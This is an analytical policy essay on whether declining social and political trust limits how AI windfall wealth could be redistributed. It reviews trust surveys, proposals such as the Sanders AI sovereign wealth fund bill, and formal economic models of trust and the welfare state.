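# Does Declining Social Trust Limit How AI-Driven Wealth Can Be Redistributed?

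## What social trust is and whether it is falling

Social trust, also called generalised trust, is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. Some economists and political scientists hold that people will let the state redistribute income or wealth, through taxes, transfers or shared ownership, only when they trust one another.

Artificial intelligence has made this older argument relevant in a new way. If AI brings unusually large profits and asset gains to a few firms and their owners (an AI windfall), governments may want to spread part of the money across the population. But Americans trust each other less than they did fifty years ago, and their willingness to share the money could be gone by the time it arrives. To judge whether this is a real danger, we need to know which kind of trust is involved, whether it is falling, and whether it limits redistribution at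 all.

Generalised trust is trust in other people, including strangers. Political trust is confidence in government, parliament, parties and politicians. Many people have one without the other, such as someone who would lend a stranger a phone but would not believe a minister. Group solidarity is the willingness to share with people one sees as members of one's own group, and it can be strong in places where very few people trust strangers.

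Low trust could limit redistribution in three ways. A legislature may never adopt a policy, because voters expect other people to free ride (by evading tax or claiming benefits falsely) or expect officials to waste or steal the money. A country may adopt the policy but keep it small. Or the policy may start at a decent size, but a later government cuts it or empties the fund that pays for it. Trust need not matter equally in each case. A single cheque to every adult requires little trust, because people can check their own bank accounts. Voters who back a fund meant to pay out for fifty years have to trust politicians who have not yet taken office. Distrust may also reduce the money available to share, since people who distrust both the state and their fellow citizens are less likely to pay their taxes (Justino and Samarin 2024, *Trust in a Changing World*).

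### What the survey questions measure

Almost all evidence on trends in generalised trust comes from one survey question. In the General Social Survey, a national study of American adults that the research organisation NORC has run since 1972, respondents choose between "most people can be trusted" and "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". The World Values Survey, an international project that has run national surveys since 1981, uses nearly the same wording, but its second option is "need to be very careful".

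The two answers to the traditional question, "most people can be trusted" and "you can't be too careful", are not opposites. A person can think most people are honest and still lock the door. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* reports that 55% of Americans chose trust in February 2025 when the alternative was "most people cannot be trusted". On the traditional wording, Pew's figure for 2023-24 was 34%. The gap suggests that about a fifth of American adults think well of most people but also think it wise to be careful with them, and that the traditional question counts them as distrustful.

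The wording also leaves respondents to decide who "most people" are. Someone in a small town may picture the neighbours, while someone in a capital city may picture the crowd on the underground. Our World in Data (2024), a research publisher that charts the World Values Survey answers, warns that the answers may reflect personal experience or cultural attitudes as well as trust. The question is still useful. Pew found that the same groups were less trusting whichever wording it used: younger people, women, ethnic minorities, and those with less education or income. Comparisons between groups therefore look fairly safe. Comparing a figure from one wording with a figure from another is not valid, though people often do this.

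The standard question about political trust in the United States dates from 1958. Pollsters ask how much of the time people trust the government in Washington "to do what is right", and count those who answer "just about always" or "most of the time". Critics object that the answers largely depend on who is in power, and the figures that Bell (2025), in *Public Trust in Government*, compiled for Pew support them. In May 2024, under a Democratic president, 35% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans trusted the government. By September 2025, under a Republican president, the shares were 9% and 26%. A poll by AP-NORC (2026) found the same swing in trust in information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with at least moderate trust rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. Much of the trust people report in government is therefore trust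 in their own party, which is a problem for any scheme that has to survive a change of government.

Americans' trust in government also varies by institution. *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks* (Shin, 2026) reports a survey from early 2026 in which 67% of Americans had some or a great deal of trust in the military and 56% in local government, compared with 38% in the presidency and 32% in Congress. So the same voter might accept a payment run by one public body and reject it from another.

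Outside the United States, researchers usually ask how much confidence people have in their government or parliament, from "a great deal" to "none at all". Justino and Samarin point out that "confidence" may not mean "trust" in every language and culture. In undemocratic countries, people may also overstate their support for the regime. Fewer than 3% of respondents in China and Vietnam reported no trust at all in their government, while more than half did in Peru, Brazil and Mexico. That gap is not a reliable measure of how well these countries are governed.

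Group solidarity has no equally established survey question. The closest measure is a set of items in recent World Values Survey rounds on how far people trust their family, their neighbours, people they know, people they meet for the first time, and people of another religion or nationality. Trust is highest for family and considerably lower for people of another religion or nationality. The items about insiders measure trust in them, not willingness to pay for them. Newton and Zmerli (2011), in *Three forms of trust and their association*, call this particular trust, meaning trust in specific people or groups, either because one knows them or because they belong to one's own group. Using the 2005-07 round, they found that it was positively associated with trust in strangers, although some scholars had supposed that strong trust in one's own kind crowds out trust in strangers. People who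 trusted strangers nearly always trusted their own circle too, but many who trusted their own circle did not trust strangers. Both kinds of social trust seemed necessary but not sufficient for political trust. These are survey associations, so they don't show which kind of trust comes first.

### How far countries differ

Social trust varies widely between countries. According to Our World in Data, over 60% of people in the Nordic countries tell the World Values Survey that most people can be trusted, compared with around 26% in France and Italy and about 5% in Colombia and Peru. Newton and Zmerli found that more than half the population gave the trusting answer in only eight of the 93 countries in the 2000 survey, and five of those eight were rich countries in northwestern Europe.

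Pew's newer wording, which omits the "careful" option, raises all the trust figures but keeps countries in roughly the same order. In Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don't around the world* (2025), which covers 25 countries, 83% of Swedes said most people can be trusted, compared with 55% of Americans and 14% of Turks. The median was 59% in the high-income countries and 27% in the middle-income ones. The United States had the highest income per person of the 25 but only about as much trust as Spain or Indonesia.

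### The American record

The evidence that social trust is falling comes mainly from the United States, and the evidence of a long-run decline there is strong. *Americans' Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of General Social Survey respondents who said "most people can be trusted" fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. Each recent generation has been less trusting than the one before it, so trust has fallen partly because older Americans have died and younger ones have replaced them.

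Trust has changed much less in recent years. Pew asked almost 37,000 people the same question in 2023-24 and again got 34%. On the "cannot be trusted" wording, the trusting share was 52% in 2018 and 55% in 2025. Pew also surveyed the same group of more than 4,000 people in March 2020 and February 2025. Over that period, which included a pandemic and two changes of president, 14% moved from distrust to trust and 11% moved the other way. People who did not live comfortably were more likely to lose trust than those who lived comfortably.

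One source, Well-Being in America's anonymous data essay *The Long Retreat of Trust*, suggests a new drop, putting the General Social Survey's trust figure for 2024 at 24.8%. But the survey relied mostly on in-person interviews until 2018 and switched mainly to the web in 2021, and Pew considered this change serious enough to leave the 2021 results out of its trend. The raw counts for *trustnv*, a version of the question in use since 2021, also give a higher figure: of the 630 people who chose one of the two statements in 2024, 217 chose trust, or 34% before weighting. Trust may have fallen to one in four, but the evidence is thin.

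Americans' trust in one another as voters, which is narrower than trust in strangers generally, has slipped lately. *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) reports Gallup polls in which the share with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the public's judgment in a democracy fell from 54% in 2024 to 53% in 2025 and 51% in 2026. This kind of trust may be closer to what matters for redistribution, since voters would decide how to share out a windfall.

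Political trust fell much further. In Bell's series, it was 73% in 1958, peaked at 77% in 1964 and was 17% in September 2025. It has not been above 30% since 2007. Shin's surveys put it between 17% and 20% from May 2025 to March 2026, and in October 2026 *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reported record lows in Gallup's own measures, including trust in each of the three branches of government. Most of the decline happened between the mid-1960s and 1980, through the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, and by 1980 only about a quarter of Americans trusted the federal government. Political trust has been low for most of the past half-century, so any effect on redistribution should already be visible in the country's history.

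Social and political trust overlap in the United States but are not the same. Americans who trust most people are twice as likely as other Americans to trust the federal government most of the time (22% against 11%), but most of them still do not. The racial gap is also wider for social trust. Silver and colleagues found that 40% of White Americans and 21% of Black Americans said most people can be trusted, a gap that persists after accounting for income and education. Bell's figures for political trust are 16% for White Americans and 14% for Black Americans.

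### Trends in other countries

Switzerland is the clearest counterexample to a general decline. LIVES's *Social trust in Switzerland* (2026), a summary from a Swiss research centre, describes two long-running surveys in which people rate their trust from 0 to 10. Swiss trust rose a little between 2005 and 2011 and peaked in 2017-18, and there has been no widespread fall since. People over 65 have grown more trusting but young people have not, and the researchers worry that the average will fall as the baby boomers die.

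In the European Union, average social trust has held steady or risen since the early 2000s. López-Ruiz, in *Social Trust, Political Ideology and Democratic Satisfaction in Europe*, used the European Social Survey from 2002 to 2024 and averaged three items: whether people can be trusted, whether they try to be fair and whether they try to be helpful. In the older member states of the north and west, the mean rose from 5.28 out of 10 in 2002-10 to 5.53 in 2023-24. In the south it barely moved, from 4.61 to 4.69. In five countries that joined in 2004 or later, it rose from 4.15 to 4.71 and caught up with the south. These averages can hide declines in individual countries. In Pew's surveys, trust in France was 6 percentage points lower in 2025 than in 2020, while it rose by 13 points in Germany and 12 in Sweden. The 2020 figures come from the first months of the pandemic, so they may not be a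 typical baseline.

Trust has also fallen recently in two other rich countries. Australian National University's *Australians less likely to trust each other than at any time* (2026) finds that trust in other people is at its lowest level this decade, based on a June 2026 poll of more than 3,500 adults. In Ireland, trust in most people fell between 2023 and 2025, according to official statistics reported in the Meath Chronicle's *Level of trust in most people down, figures show* (2026). Two years is a short time, so the Irish drop may not last.

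Justino and Samarin find that the share of World Values Survey respondents worldwide who trusted most people fell slightly, from 27% in 2005 to 24% in 2022, and that the decline came almost entirely from low- and middle-income countries. In the United States, Britain and Australia, trust in other people rose between the 2005-09 and 2017-22 survey rounds, while trust in government fell.

Political trust has dropped more sharply. The share of people with no trust at all in their government or parliament rose from just over 16% in 2005 to almost a quarter in the latest round. Trust in government fell by 32% in Africa, 44% in Latin America and 5% in Europe. The set of countries changes from round to round, so comparing only the countries surveyed both times is more reliable. Justino and Samarin report that political trust fell in 19 of 35 such countries, though their lists include 21. By those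 lists, trust in other people fell in ten.

Social trust has fallen in the United States since the 1970s, in Australia, France and Ireland in the past few years, and in a number of poorer countries. It has not fallen in Switzerland, Germany or most of the European Union. Political trust has fallen in roughly twice as many countries as social trust, but the decline is not universal. In high-income countries as a group, 39% of people trusted their government in 2005-09 and 40% did in 2017-22.

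## Proposals for sharing AI wealth

By December 2026, none of the main American or British proposals for sharing AI wealth had become law. They range from a few paragraphs to dozens of pages of legal text. How much trust each would need depends on who pays, who holds the money before it is paid out (the custodian), who decides how much to pay out, and who receives it.

In 2020, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford proposed a Windfall Clause, a promise that AI firms would sign in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. It needed no new tax, so it depended on firms keeping their promise once they had made the profits. Most of the 2026 proposals make governments responsible for sharing the wealth.

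### The Sanders bill

The most detailed proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable only in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, leaving its existing owners with half the company. If it later issued ten more shares to its staff, it would owe the Treasury another ten, so the public would still own half.

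The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics or large AI models. The threshold is based on receipts, not profits, so loss-making firms would pay too. Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone $1,000 a month* (2026) calls this choice savvy. (The payment would be yearly, not monthly as the headline states.) Firms with other lines of business would have 90 days to split them off, according to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

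The custodian would be a new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members would serve five-year terms, could own no stake in the companies, and could lose their jobs only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The commission would vote the public's shares and place representatives on company boards.

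The payout rule is much looser than the publicity suggests. The bill authorises Congress to appropriate up to 5% of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs, for direct payments and for things like health care, education and housing. Congress would decide the split, so one Congress could pay out the whole sum as cheques and the next could spend it all on housing or appropriate nothing.

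The Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, lists one sponsor and no action since. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders will have to reintroduce it to revive it.

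### What the Sanders dividend would be worth

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, valued the fund at $7 trillion. If Congress paid out the full 5% in cash, it would distribute $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 342 million US residents. The payment would rise and fall with share prices. The table excludes running costs.

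| Situation | Average fund value | Payout at 5% | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,023 |
| Shares halve midway through the year | $5.25 trillion | $262.5 billion | $768 |
| Shares stay at half for a full year | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $512 |

The middle row follows from the bill's formula, which averages the fund's value at the end of each month in the fiscal year. Averaging softens a crash for a few months at most. Sanders's office replies that if values fall, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". This is partly right, because the Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares and so couldn't lose money it had spent. But anyone who had come to rely on the cheque would lose half of it.

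Finding the cash is a harder problem. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, and he acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total for the fund to receive $350 billion. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, a critical essay on the plan, Cameron (2026) points out that technology companies usually reinvest their profits, and that a 5% yield is about ten times what their shares normally pay. At a tenth of the promised yield, the cheque would be about $100.

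The fund could raise the rest by selling shares. Roll Call reported that it would not be allowed to, but the bill says only that no payout shall require a sale. If the commission sold 5% of its holding every year, it would have about 60% of the holding left after ten years, which would reduce its stake in each company from 50% to 30%. Until these companies earn much more than they do today, the public probably cannot have both a large cheque and a lasting half of the votes. When asked what would happen if the companies continued to make no profit, Sanders said, "We will see what happens", according to *Make AI work for ordinary people* (Munis, 2026).

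### Voluntary stakes and the Trump administration

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in both AI companies and the wider economy. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and neither the payout rule nor the custodian has been decided.

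Under a voluntary plan, companies would donate the shares. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reports industry guesses of 1% to 5% of each firm. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes very preliminary talks in July about a 5% stake in OpenAI, with other AI developers giving a similar share. Sanders's $7 trillion is half the value of the companies his bill covers, so 5% of the same companies would be worth $700 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each resident about $100, or $20 if the stakes were 1%. Even these sums assume that every company joins, which nobody could compel. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked more like a political move than a real benefit for the public.

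It isn't clear whether OpenAI's offer still stands. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Sanders in June that the public should own some equity in AI companies but that he could not support 50%. Cameron cites a later press report that Altman privately rejected the idea of a government stake.

President Trump has said much more about public ownership than he has done. In February 2025 he ordered officials to plan a national sovereign wealth fund, but Columbia Gorge News noted in June 2026 that none existed. *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him telling a reporter that month that "the public will become very rich" from government stakes in AI companies. Munis cites reporting that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, the government's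 new investment accounts for children. When *TIME* asked Trump about AI stakes in an October interview, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Axios expects that any deal with AI developers would need an act of Congress, because the law that let the government take its 9.9% stake in the chip maker Intel covers only semiconductors.

Trump Accounts are also the project of Brad Gerstner, a venture capitalist who lobbied for the law that created them. His approach relies on voluntary gifts rather than taxes. Fortune (2025) reported on the largest early gift, $6.25 billion from the computer maker Michael Dell and his wife Susan. In Fox Business' *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts*, Gerstner predicts more than $100 billion in further private commitments within a year. This approach should appeal to people who distrust politicians, because each child has their own account and no official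 decides every year how much to release. It reaches fewer people than a universal payment would, because the accounts are for children and families have to claim them. Giving AI shares this way would also require changing the rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that accounts of this type can hold only index funds, not a stake in AI companies, and proposes widening both what they may hold and who may have one.

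### Taxes, basic income and Byrne's British fund

The AI company Anthropic published its proposals alongside *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei argues that if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, a significant part of the labour force will need long-term income support. He suggests a basic income funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, and mentions capital accounts for everyone as an alternative.

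Anthropic ties its recommendations to the level of unemployment. At around 5%, it favours capital accounts, training grants and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. At 10%, its priority is more generous unemployment insurance. It leaves basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity sharing for "unprecedented" unemployment, where it says it is less certain about the right answers. Waiting makes sense if the job losses never come, but otherwise Congress would have to set up the largest of these programmes in the middle of a labour market crisis.

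A simpler idea is to tax AI profits and divide the proceeds equally. Axios mentions suggestions that companies hand over a percentage of pre-tax income, or that the government tax tokens, the chunks of text that AI models process. No one would need to manage a portfolio or vote shares. The weakness of a profit tax is again the lack of profit. A 10% tax would need $3.5 trillion of AI profits a year to match the Sanders cheque. A token tax would raise money even from unprofitable firms, because it is charged on use, but companies would pass some of the cost on to customers.

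Basic income paid from general taxation is the oldest of these ideas and the most expensive. Paying every US resident $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, nearly twelve times the Sanders payout. Trammell and Ho's *Controlling the capital after AGI*, a survey of ways to redistribute wealth once AI can do most human work, compares how the state could hand out the money but not how it could raise it. That is reasonable for studying the economics, but the source of the money matters a lot for trust. A voter who suspects other people of dodging their taxes has a reason to oppose a payment funded by everyone's income tax, but that suspicion is no reason to oppose one funded by OpenAI's shareholders.

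In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne wants to turn the government's Sovereign AI Fund into a National AI Dividend Fund. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) describes a permanent public fund that takes a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help to create private wealth. His leading example is grid connections, which data centre developers badly need and the state can help to speed up. Microsoft has been offered connection dates as late as 2033. The companies would be paying for something they want, so the proposal is less like a confiscation than the Sanders tax is.

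Byrne also reverses the usual argument about trust. He expects workers to adopt AI slowly if they see no benefit to themselves, and he proposes the fund as a way to close what he calls the trust gap. If he is right, low trust is a reason to share the wealth early rather than wait for trust to recover, which may take a long time.

### Whom people would have to trust

| Plan | Who pays | Custodian | Who sets the payout | Who receives | Whom people must trust |
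|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Owners of large AI firms | Commission inside the Treasury | Congress, each year, up to 5% | Everyone in the US, in cash or services | The government; companies, to pay dividends |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | AI firms that volunteer | Undecided; probably a federal body | Undecided | Every citizen | Companies, to give; then the government |
| Gifts to Trump Accounts (Gerstner) | Donors and companies | An account for each child | Congress, through the account rules | Children whose families claim | Donors and companies |
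| Amodei's income support | AI firms or investors, through tax | Treasury | Congress, after lasting job losses | Displaced workers, or everyone | The government; fellow claimants, if only the displaced qualify |
| Byrne's dividend fund | Firms that benefit from public assets | UK state fund | Presumably ministers and Parliament | The British public | The government |
| Dividend from a tax on AI profits | Profitable AI firms | Treasury | Legislature | Everyone | Companies, to report profits honestly; the government |
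| Basic income from general taxation | All taxpayers | Treasury | Legislature, in each budget | Everyone | Fellow taxpayers; the government |

The plans most exposed to fears of free riding are basic income funded by general taxation and Amodei's income support, if that support goes only to people who can show that they lost their jobs to AI. The other plans give voters much less reason to worry that their neighbours will free ride. But nearly all of them require people to trust the government for decades, and few Americans trust it now.

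### The main objections

Opponents of the Sanders bill call it an expropriation. David Sacks, until recently Trump's chief adviser on AI, called government equity a "stupidity tax" and warned of nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). The bill would override company charters and any shareholder right to vote on new shares, and the owners would receive nothing in return. Sanders replies that AI is a "public resource" because companies trained it on the books, code and conversations of hundreds of millions of people without asking or paying them. This is a decent argument for some public share, but it doesn't explain why the share should be 50% rather than 5%. It also applies less well to the makers of chips and robots, whom the bill would also tax.

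Critics worry at least as much about political control of the fund. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* raises this concern in its headline. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that government representatives with identical goals would sit on the boards of rival companies, an arrangement that American competition law normally forbids. The bill bars the commission from coordinating competitors, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

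Sanders doesn't deny that the commission would be powerful. He wants the public to be able to "say no" to harmful projects, as he put it in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*. His safeguards are the limit of four members per party, the restrictions on firing members, and a public record of the commission's votes, released at least quarterly. His office describes the lists of nominees as bipartisan, but under the bill they come from the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, who may well both belong to the president's party. Senior members of the other party would have to be consulted on five of the seven seats, but not on the chair or vice-chair. Since people's trust in the federal government changes with the party in the White House, perhaps half the country would distrust the commission at any given time.

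The third objection is that a government that owns part of an industry may stop regulating it properly. In July, while OpenAI was negotiating over its 5% offer, the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. Axios noted that a stake would give the government a financial interest in that decision. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that this financial interest is what attracts the companies, and that a fund may protect them from both regulation and competition. OpenAI answers that a stake would give the public a share of the gains, but this doesn't address the conflict of interest.

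The Sanders bill deals more directly with the conflict between public goals and the dividend. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, and its board representatives could pursue these goals even at the company's expense. Cameron rightly objects that this works against the dividend, because a fund that slows its companies down will have less to pay out. But the bill at least makes the conflict explicit and gives the public goals priority.

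It is also unclear whether the public could track the money. The administration has already spent $27 billion on stakes in about 30 companies. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) found that the stakes in private firms appear in no public securities filings, and that federal budget rules, which mostly cover grants and loans, make the proceeds hard to trace. The magazine also reported that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares months after the government took its stake. The White House says that his children manage his assets in a trust, and no one has alleged insider trading. Income from the stakes goes back to the government with no set purpose. Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly twenty years, sees no rule that would direct income from AI shares to the people AI harms (*16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could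 displace workers*, 2026).

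## Formal models of trust and redistribution

The argument that redistribution needs trust starts with free riding. A voter may be willing to pay high taxes for the sick and the unemployed. But if she suspects that others dodge their taxes and claim benefits they aren't entitled to, her money helps fewer of the people she meant it for, and she may prefer to keep it. The political scientists Bo Rothstein and Eric Uslaner used this idea to explain why Scandinavia's large welfare states last. They argued that Scandinavians pay high taxes because they are convinced that their compatriots pay too. *Trust and the Welfare State* (Algan, Cahuc and Sangnier, 2014) traces the idea back to Adam Smith, although he was writing about political trust. Smith thought people might pay tax willingly where they had "entire confidence in their magistrates".

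Lower trust need not mean less redistribution, because free riders also vote and have their own reasons to favor a large welfare state. Algan and colleagues built a model that includes their votes.

### Civic and uncivic voters

In the model, a share α of the population is civic. Civic people pay their taxes and claim only the benefits they are entitled to. The rest are uncivic and cheat on both taxes and benefits whenever they gain from it.

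Everyone votes on a tax and a benefit before knowing what they will earn. Each person then earns a high income y with probability π, or a low income y₀ otherwise. High earners owe a tax t, which pays for a benefit b to low earners. With probability 1 − p, a high earner has the chance to hide the income, for example by working off the books. Uncivic people hide it whenever they can and claim the benefit as well, while civic people never hide it.

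The government's budget has to balance:

πt[α + p(1 − α)] = [(1 − π) + π(1 − p)(1 − α)]b

The left side is the tax paid by civic high earners and by uncivic high earners whose income the tax office can see. The right side is the money paid out to low earners and to uncivic high earners who have hidden their income. Each high earner who successfully hides income therefore reduces tax revenue and adds a recipient.

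An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one (the model uses the logarithm of consumption), so civic people value the welfare state as insurance. The tax they prefer is:

t = (1 − π)y − y₀ × [(1 − π) + π(1 − p)(1 − α)] / [α + p(1 − α)]

The fraction compares the share of people who claim with the share of high earners who pay. When α falls, more people claim and fewer high earners pay, so the fraction grows and the preferred tax falls.

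Suppose y is 100, y₀ is 20, π is 0.8 and p is 0.6. If everyone is civic, the fraction is 0.2 and the preferred tax is 20 − 4 = 16. With four high earners for every low earner, that tax pays for a benefit of 64. High and low earners both end up with 84, so they are fully insured.

If only half the population is civic, 36% of people claim instead of 20%, and only 80% of high earners pay. The fraction rises to 0.45 and the preferred tax falls to 20 − 9 = 11, which pays for a benefit of about 19.6. High earners who pay their tax keep 89, while low earners have less than 40. Civic people's preferences are the same as before, but the insurance is much worse value because each extra dollar of tax adds less than two dollars to the benefit, down from four.

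The size of the welfare state voters choose depends heavily on how easily people can hide their income. If uncivic high earners could hide theirs nine times out of ten, a bare majority of civic voters would choose no welfare state.

The model also assumes that voters judge α correctly. If everyone was honest but voters believed that half were cheats, they would still choose a tax of 11. That tax would raise enough for a benefit of 44, more than twice what they expected. So falling trust can shrink a welfare state even if people are as honest as before.

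### Why the welfare state has two peaks

At any value of α, uncivic people want a larger welfare state than civic people do, because they pay taxes less often and collect benefits more often. Like civic people, they want a larger one when α is higher, because there is more money for them to take.

The majority sets the tax, so uncivic voters choose it when α is below one half and civic voters choose it when α is one half or more. The table continues the example.

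| Share of civic people (α) | Who decides | Tax | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uncivic voters | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| 0.25 | Uncivic voters | 32.1 | 40.9 |
| Just below 0.5 | Uncivic voters | 36.8 | 65.5 |
| 0.5 | Civic voters | 11.0 | 19.6 |
| 0.75 | Civic voters | 13.8 | 35.4 |
| 1 | Civic voters | 16.0 | 64.0 |

The benefit rises with α, falls sharply once civic voters decide policy, and then rises again. It is almost the same at both peaks, but taxpayers at the low-trust peak pay more than twice as much for it. Algan and colleagues propose that this is why Italy, France and Belgium have welfare states as large as the Scandinavian ones, and they look for the same pattern in data on rich countries.

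A fall in trust can therefore shrink or enlarge the welfare state, depending on where a country starts. In the example, a fall in α from 1 to 0.5 cuts the benefit by more than two thirds, and a slight further fall more than triples it. But the larger welfare state isn't good news, since Algan and colleagues show that any compromise between the two groups' interests would set a lower tax than uncivic voters choose.

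The two peaks don't depend on the crude division of everyone into honest people and cheats. They remain in a version of the model where people feel differing amounts of discomfort about cheating, and each is honest if the discomfort outweighs the gain. In this version, honesty also depends on policy, because a more generous benefit makes cheating more tempting. A welfare state that starts out with honest citizens could slowly undermine the honesty it relies on.

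### Fines and dishonest officials

The low-trust peak depends on cheats going unpunished. *Civic capital and support for the welfare state* (Cerqueti, Sabatini and Ventura, 2016) adds inspectors to the model. A cheat they catch loses the benefit and must pay both the tax and a fine. If the fine is large enough, uncivic people want a smaller welfare state than civic people do, and the low-trust peak should disappear. The relation would then run in one direction, as Rothstein and Uslaner's argument implies. The model leaves the fines and recovered tax out of the government's budget, so it understates how much inspections help honest people.

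Welfare officials can also be dishonest. In *Efficient and Inefficient Welfare States* (2011), Algan, Cahuc and Sangnier use an earlier version of their model, which assumes that officials are as honest as the rest of the population. Revenue handled by uncivic officials is lost, so only a share α of total revenue reaches claimants.

When half the population is civic, adding this loss to the worked example cuts the tax that civic voters prefer from 11 to 2, and the benefit from 19.6 to about 1.8. If half the officials were dishonest but all the citizens were honest, the tax would be 12 and the benefit 24. Civic voters would still support a reduced benefit despite cheating by citizens alone or officials alone, but the two together leave almost no welfare state.

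Ablyatifov and Lukyanov (2025), in *Optimal Taxation under Imperfect Trust*, isolate the effect of distrust in government. In their model, citizens believe that the government is honest with probability θ and will otherwise divert all the tax revenue. They are sure to pay the tax but expect to receive public services only with probability θ. If trust is below a threshold, the optimal tax rate is zero, even though people value the services. The threshold is the welfare households lose from a dollar of tax divided by the welfare they gain from a dollar of honest public spending.

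In the simplest case of Ablyatifov and Lukyanov's model, the best tax rate is 1 − 1/(θY), where θ is people's trust in the government and Y is the size of the economy in the model's units. If Y is 2, the best rate is a half when people trust the government completely (θ = 1), a third when θ is 0.75, and zero when θ is 0.5 or less. They conclude that governments with little credibility should build it up before they raise taxes. This seems right for a tax that the whole population pays, but it is less convincing when somebody else pays.

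### Basic income paid for by cutting services

Gubello (2023), in *Social Trust and the Support for Universal Basic Income*, asks how much basic income people want when the tax rate is fixed and every dollar has to come out of other public services. In this model each person believes that the money left for services is:

g = τ(ȳ − e)(1 − λ) − κ̃b

Here τ is the tax rate, ȳ is average income and b is the basic income. Generalised mistrust enters as e, the amount of income per head that a person thinks others hide from the tax office. Political mistrust is λ, which runs from 0 (full trust) towards 1, and it enters twice. A mistrustful person thinks that the government wastes a share of all its revenue, and also expects the basic income to cost more to deliver than the government has announced. The perceived cost of delivering one dollar is:

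κ̃ = κ(1 − λ) + κ̂λ

where κ is the announced cost and κ̂ is the higher cost that a complete sceptic would expect.

People weigh extra cash against lost services. For most of them, the preferred payment is:

b = (qκ̃)^(1/(a − 1)) − y(1 − τ)

In this formula, q is how much people value public services, a (between 0 and 1) controls how quickly extra cash loses value as a person gets richer, and y(1 − τ) is the person's income after tax. Generalised mistrust, e, no longer appears, and political mistrust enters only through the delivery cost κ̃.

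Gubello gives two reasons why generalised mistrust does not affect support for a basic income. First, nobody can falsely claim a payment that everyone gets. Second, people expect the same tax evasion with or without a basic income, so it gives them no reason to prefer one use of the money to another.

The example uses invented numbers, with money in thousands of dollars, and sets a = 0.5, q = 0.25, κ = 0.8 and κ̂ = 1.2. In one column, people believe the state collects 20 per head. In the other, they believe it collects only 16 because of evasion.

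| Person | Preferred payment if the state collects 20 | Preferred payment if it collects 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Has 10 after tax, trusts the government fully (λ = 0) | 15 | 15 |
| Has 10 after tax, half trusts it (λ = 0.5) | 6 | 6 |
| Has no other income, half trusts it (λ = 0.5) | 10 | 8 |

For people who have 10 after tax, expecting more evasion does not change the payment they prefer, while losing half their trust in the government cuts it by 60%. But the person with no other income would like a payment of 16, which is more than the whole budget could cover, and so wants all of it spent on the payment. Anything that shrinks the budget, including evasion, then shrinks the payment. The same is true for people who put no value on public services. Gubello considers this case unlikely, because it requires a small budget, very cheap delivery, or people who care little about public services.

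The result also fails if the government raises taxes to pay for the basic income. Evasion then reduces revenue from the new tax, and honest people pay more tax to fund the same payment, as in the model of Algan and colleagues. Gubello's survey results fit this, since generalised mistrust is associated with lower support for policies that raise taxes.

Gubello doesn't discuss another condition, the model's assumption that each dollar cut from services hurts equally, however much is left. It is more realistic to assume that the first cuts hurt less than the last. Someone who believes that evasion has already left hospitals short of money would then be more reluctant to cut them further and want a smaller basic income. Generalised mistrust would matter again, though probably less than when new taxes are involved.

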